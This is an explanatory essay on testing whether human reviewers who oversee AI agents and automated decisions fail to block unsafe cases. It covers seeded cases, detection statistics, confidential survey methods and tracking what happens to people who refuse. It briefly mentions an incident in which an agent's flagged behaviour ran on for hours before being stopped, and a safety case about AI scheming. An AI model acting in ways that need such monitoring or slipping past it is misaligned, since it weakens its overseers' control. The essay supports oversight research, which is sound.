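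Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, know of no comparable public test of the people who review AI agents inside AI companies. Testers have planted faults to see what the automated monitors miss, but not what the human reviewers behind them miss. At Anthropic, the monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people read about 50 of them.

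Suppose testers plant 300 unsafe cases and the reviewer approves none. Her true approval rate for such cases, *p*, could still be above zero. The chance that she would block all 300 is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5 per cent if *p* is 1 per cent, and smaller if *p* is higher. The testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that *p* is below about 1 per cent.

For any number of cases *n*, the limit is the value of *p* that solves

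(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) urged surgeons to use it when a colleague reports a series of operations without a disaster. In the published series it examined, no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel, but the smallest series was still compatible with a risk of 12 in 100.

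A single approval among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent. The test would also take 60 weeks if one in ten of the 50 transcripts that people read each week at Anthropic were planted. Several reviewers can share the cases, but the result then describes the group and may hide one member who approves far more than the others.

A reviewer who blocks everything would pass this test, so *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) recommends counting false alarms on safe cases too. It combines the two counts in a standard measure of how well someone tells unsafe cases from safe ones:

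*d′* = *z*(share of unsafe cases blocked) − *z*(share of safe cases blocked)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations. Comparing *d′* values helps distinguish an inattentive reviewer from a reluctant one. In the earlier threshold model, a reviewer with nothing to fear blocks 76 per cent of unsafe cases and 9 per cent of safe ones, which gives a *d′* of about 2. Under a moderate threat, she blocks 36 per cent and 0.8 per cent, and her *d′* is still about 2. She can tell the cases apart as well as before but needs stronger evidence to refuse. An inattentive reviewer who blocks 36 per cent of unsafe cases and 9 per cent of safe ones has a *d′* of only about 1.

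With 100 unsafe and 100 safe cases, the standard error of *d′* is about 0.25 for a typical reviewer, and increasing the safe cases to 400 reduces it to 0.16. Testing a reviewer who rarely blocks a safe case requires even more of them. A high *d′* with few refusals doesn't prove that a reviewer is afraid, because she may believe that delays do more harm than her employer's critics think. A frightened reviewer who has stopped reading the files will have a low *d′*, so *d′* alone can't distinguish her from an inattentive one.

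### Refusals that cost something

Seeded cases measure only how reviewers handle the kinds of error that testers plant, and most tests plant errors that reviewers can refuse with little consequence. An airport screener who stops a bag delays one passenger and does what her employer wants. Her score is good evidence that she pays attention, but it doesn't show whether she would refuse something when refusing would cost her employer millions or embarrass a minister.

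Testers can get closer to answering that question by planting the same error in cheap and expensive cases. Suppose they plant 200 files in which an insurer's software wrongly recommends refusing treatment, and randomly assign a $500 treatment to 100 of them and a $100,000 treatment to the other 100. If the reviewer corrects 90 of the cheap cases and 50 of the expensive ones, the difference is 40 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11. The errors were equally easy to see, so the price must have affected the reviewer's decisions. A government office could do the same by randomly assigning some of its planted cases to a programme that a minister has promised to deliver.

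This is much harder for the release of an AI model, because a company launches only a few important models a year and everyone involved knows which ones are real. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flawed proposals from AI agents among the decisions that a company reserves for people, such as approving a large training run, and counting how many of the flawed proposals people override. Even these decisions may be too rare to give precise figures. Testers could also plant a fault in one part of a release file, such as a missing result in a safety report.

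People behave differently when they suspect a test, so Pistillo and colleagues expect tests with planted cases to overstate how well people do on real ones. The problem is worse when the test is meant to show whether reviewers are afraid to refuse. Blocking a planted case doesn't hurt the employer, so a frightened reviewer who recognises one can refuse it safely and look brave. Her manager shouldn't know which cases are planted either, so that the testers can also see whether he presses her to change her mind. Someone outside the reporting line has to keep the list of planted cases and cancel any she approves before it does harm.

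Delay matters when a reviewer supervises a system that is already running. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but two and a half hours passed before the run was stopped. The times alone don't show whether the cause was a technical difficulty or hesitation, but a log of when the reviewer decided to stop the run, and whose permission she sought, would help to distinguish them.

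### Comparing private and official judgements

To separate the frightened reviewer from the inattentive one, testers need to know what she thought as well as what she did. Suppose they plant 100 unsafe cases and ask her for a confidential opinion on each before she gives her official decision. She privately flags 75 as unsafe but officially blocks only 35, all of them among the 75. The other 40 are suppressed refusals, so she suppressed

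40 / 75 = 53 per cent

of the refusals she thought justified. With 75 cases, the margin of error is about 11 points. In the earlier formula, *d* is 75 per cent and *u* is 47 per cent. If she had privately flagged only 35, the official result would have been the same, but she would have suppressed nothing, and training would help her more than protection.

A reviewer may flag cases more freely when her opinion is private and has no consequences. Testers should therefore ask for her private opinion on safe cases as well as unsafe ones. If she privately flags 30 of 100 safe cases but officially blocks only 2, part of the gap between her private and official answers comes from a lower threshold for flagging cases in private.

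The larger difficulty is keeping the private answers private. If a reviewer privately writes "unsafe" and then signs the approval, her employer or a court could use the note to blame her after an accident. If she thinks her manager might see it, she will write "safe" both times, and the test will find no suppressed refusals. An outside body, such as a university, could collect the answers and report only totals for groups large enough that nobody could work out who said what. Promises of confidentiality may not withstand a court order, so the body should delete the names as soon as it has matched the two sets of answers.

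The test also creates an ethical problem. The reviewer can't know which cases are planted, so she has to give private opinions on real ones too. The outside body may then learn that a dangerous real case is about to go ahead. It can hardly ignore this, but if it intervenes, her manager may guess who raised the alarm.

A different design avoids this by asking each reviewer for only one of the two answers. Testers randomly divide comparable reviewers into two groups and give both the same planted files. The first group reviews the files as part of its ordinary work and makes official decisions. The second reviews them in an anonymous exercise where the answers have no consequences. If the second group flags 75 per cent and the first blocks 35 per cent, the 40-point gap is evidence of suppression, though it doesn't show which refusals any individual suppressed. The second group may also have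 read more carefully because it knew it was in an exercise, so it should have the same workload and time limits as the first.

### A survey that protects the people who answer

A cheaper test is to ask reviewers whether, in the past year, they approved a case they thought unsafe because they expected trouble if they refused. But anyone who answers "yes" admits to a breach of duty and accuses her employer, so a low number of "yes" answers would be weak evidence that reviewers are free to refuse.

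A method called hard garbling makes it safer to answer. A computer changes a known share of "no" answers to "yes" at random and never changes a "yes". If *g* is that share and *y* is the share of answers recorded as "yes", the true rate is

(*y* − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

If *g* is 20 per cent and 36 per cent of answers are recorded as "yes", the true rate is (0.36 − 0.20) / 0.80, or 20 per cent. Of every 36 people marked "yes", 16 would have said "no", so if a manager got hold of the records, anyone marked "yes" could plausibly say the answer came from the computer.

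In an older method, randomised response, the person answering does the randomising, for example by rolling a die in private to decide which of two questions to answer. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, report that people often ignore those instructions and give the safest answer. Hard garbling doesn't require people to follow any randomising instructions.

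Laura Boudreau, Sylvain Chassang, Ada González-Torres and Rachel Heath tested the method with a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh whose managers wanted to know how common harassment was. In 2021, interviewers telephoned 2,245 of its workers and asked whether their direct supervisor had threatened them, or physically or sexually harassed them, in the past year. According to J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*, the researchers randomly divided the workers into nine groups, which received different combinations of three techniques. The first was hard garbling; interviewers told these workers that the computer would automatically record one in five answers as "yes". The second was a longer friendly conversation to build trust, and the third was to leave out questions about the worker's team and supervisor. A comparison group got an ordinary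 survey.

| Type of harassment | Workers reporting it in the ordinary survey | Increase with hard garbling |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | 4.5 points (45%) |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 points (290%) |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 points (271%) |

The increases are corrected for the answers that the computer changed. Neither of the other two techniques had a clear effect across all types of harassment, although in the 2022 version of the paper, leaving out the team and supervisor increased some reports. All the workers had received a strong promise of confidentiality, but with that alone, many had evidently stayed silent.

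The researchers couldn't check whether the answers were true, and deniability protects false reports as well as true ones. But VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023), the researchers' own summary, says even the higher figures are probably too low. It also reports that among teams where one worker reported a particular type of harassment, fewer than one in five had a second worker who reported it. A system that acts only when several people complain would therefore miss most cases, and an employer that waits for a second reviewer to object may have the same problem.

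Garbled answers can't justify dismissing a manager, because some of the people who seem to accuse him made no accusation. VoxDev suggests milder responses, such as training or a closer look at the manager's conduct, and a proper investigation before anything more severe.

The method also needs many respondents. With 100 reviewers, an estimate of 20 per cent has a margin of error of about 12 points, compared with about 8 if everyone answered a direct question honestly. With ten reviewers, the margin is about 37 points, which makes the survey useless. Researchers can reduce the noise by fixing in advance how many answers the computer will change in each team, but this protects respondents less. If everyone knows that the computer changes exactly two answers in a team and the records contain three "yes" answers, at least one person must have said "yes".

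### What happened to the people who refused?

Reviewers judge the risk of refusing partly by what happened to the last colleague who did it. An auditor can judge that risk more systematically by listing everyone who refused something important in the past few years and tracking what happened to their pay, ratings and duties, and whether they left. The auditor should compare them with colleagues who did similar work and had similar ratings before the refusal, and choose those colleagues without knowing how their careers turned out.

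The follow-up has to last for years. VoxDev cites research by Adams-Prassl and colleagues that found that people who report violence by a co-worker have large losses of employment and earnings that last at least five years. The violence itself may cause part of those losses, so they don't measure retaliation, but they show how much an auditor could miss by stopping after six months.

The main obstacle is the small number of refusals. If five people refused and none suffered for it, the chance of reprisal could still be as high as 45 per cent, according to the exact formula behind the rule of three, which is itself too rough for so few cases. With ten people, the upper limit is 26 per cent. In the threshold model, a one-in-ten chance of dismissal was enough to let most unsafe cases through, and an auditor would need 29 refusals without a dismissal to rule out a risk that high.

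Bad outcomes are just as hard to interpret. Suppose two of five people who refused left within a year, compared with 10 per cent of their colleagues. If refusing made no difference, two or more of the five would still leave about 8 per cent of the time. The departures would be a reason to interview the people who refused, preferably by someone who doesn't work for the employer, but they wouldn't prove reprisal.

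If no reviewer has refused, there is no record of how refusals are treated. The system may be excellent, or reviewers may be too afraid of punishment to refuse. Only seeded cases or confidential answers from reviewers can help to determine which.

The auditor should also check the record for who, if anyone, reversed each refusal, whether that person had a stake in the result, and whether the defect the reviewer feared later appeared. If managers reverse one in ten of the refusals that cost the employer little and eight in ten of the expensive ones, reviewers have little authority to refuse when it would be expensive, unless the expensive refusals were much less well supported.

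### What a deployer should be able to show

Organisations often make claims about human review without any of this evidence. Google DeepMind relied on the claim that people oversee its AI systems at least as well as they oversee its human employees in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) sets out the objection that this standard was "asserted, not demonstrated". *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) lists "fictional human oversight" among the hidden risks of AI.

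Before claiming that human review makes a system safe, a deployer should produce:

- the system's error rate on a random sample that outsiders have rechecked, next to the override rate;
- the results of seeded cases, including false alarms, the number and kinds of cases, and separate figures for cases that were expensive to refuse;
- an estimate of suppressed refusals from answers that the employer could not see;
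- an account of what happened to everyone who made an important refusal, and to the refusals themselves;
- the name of the body that ran the tests, and who chose and paid it.

The EDPS recommends regular external audits that also examine whether the organisation's culture encourages people to challenge the system. The auditor needs the same independence as the reviewers.

A company with three release reviewers can't estimate most of these figures precisely. It can still publish what happened to each refusal and let an outsider interview current and former reviewers. It should also say that nobody has measured how often its reviewers approve a release they believe is unsafe.
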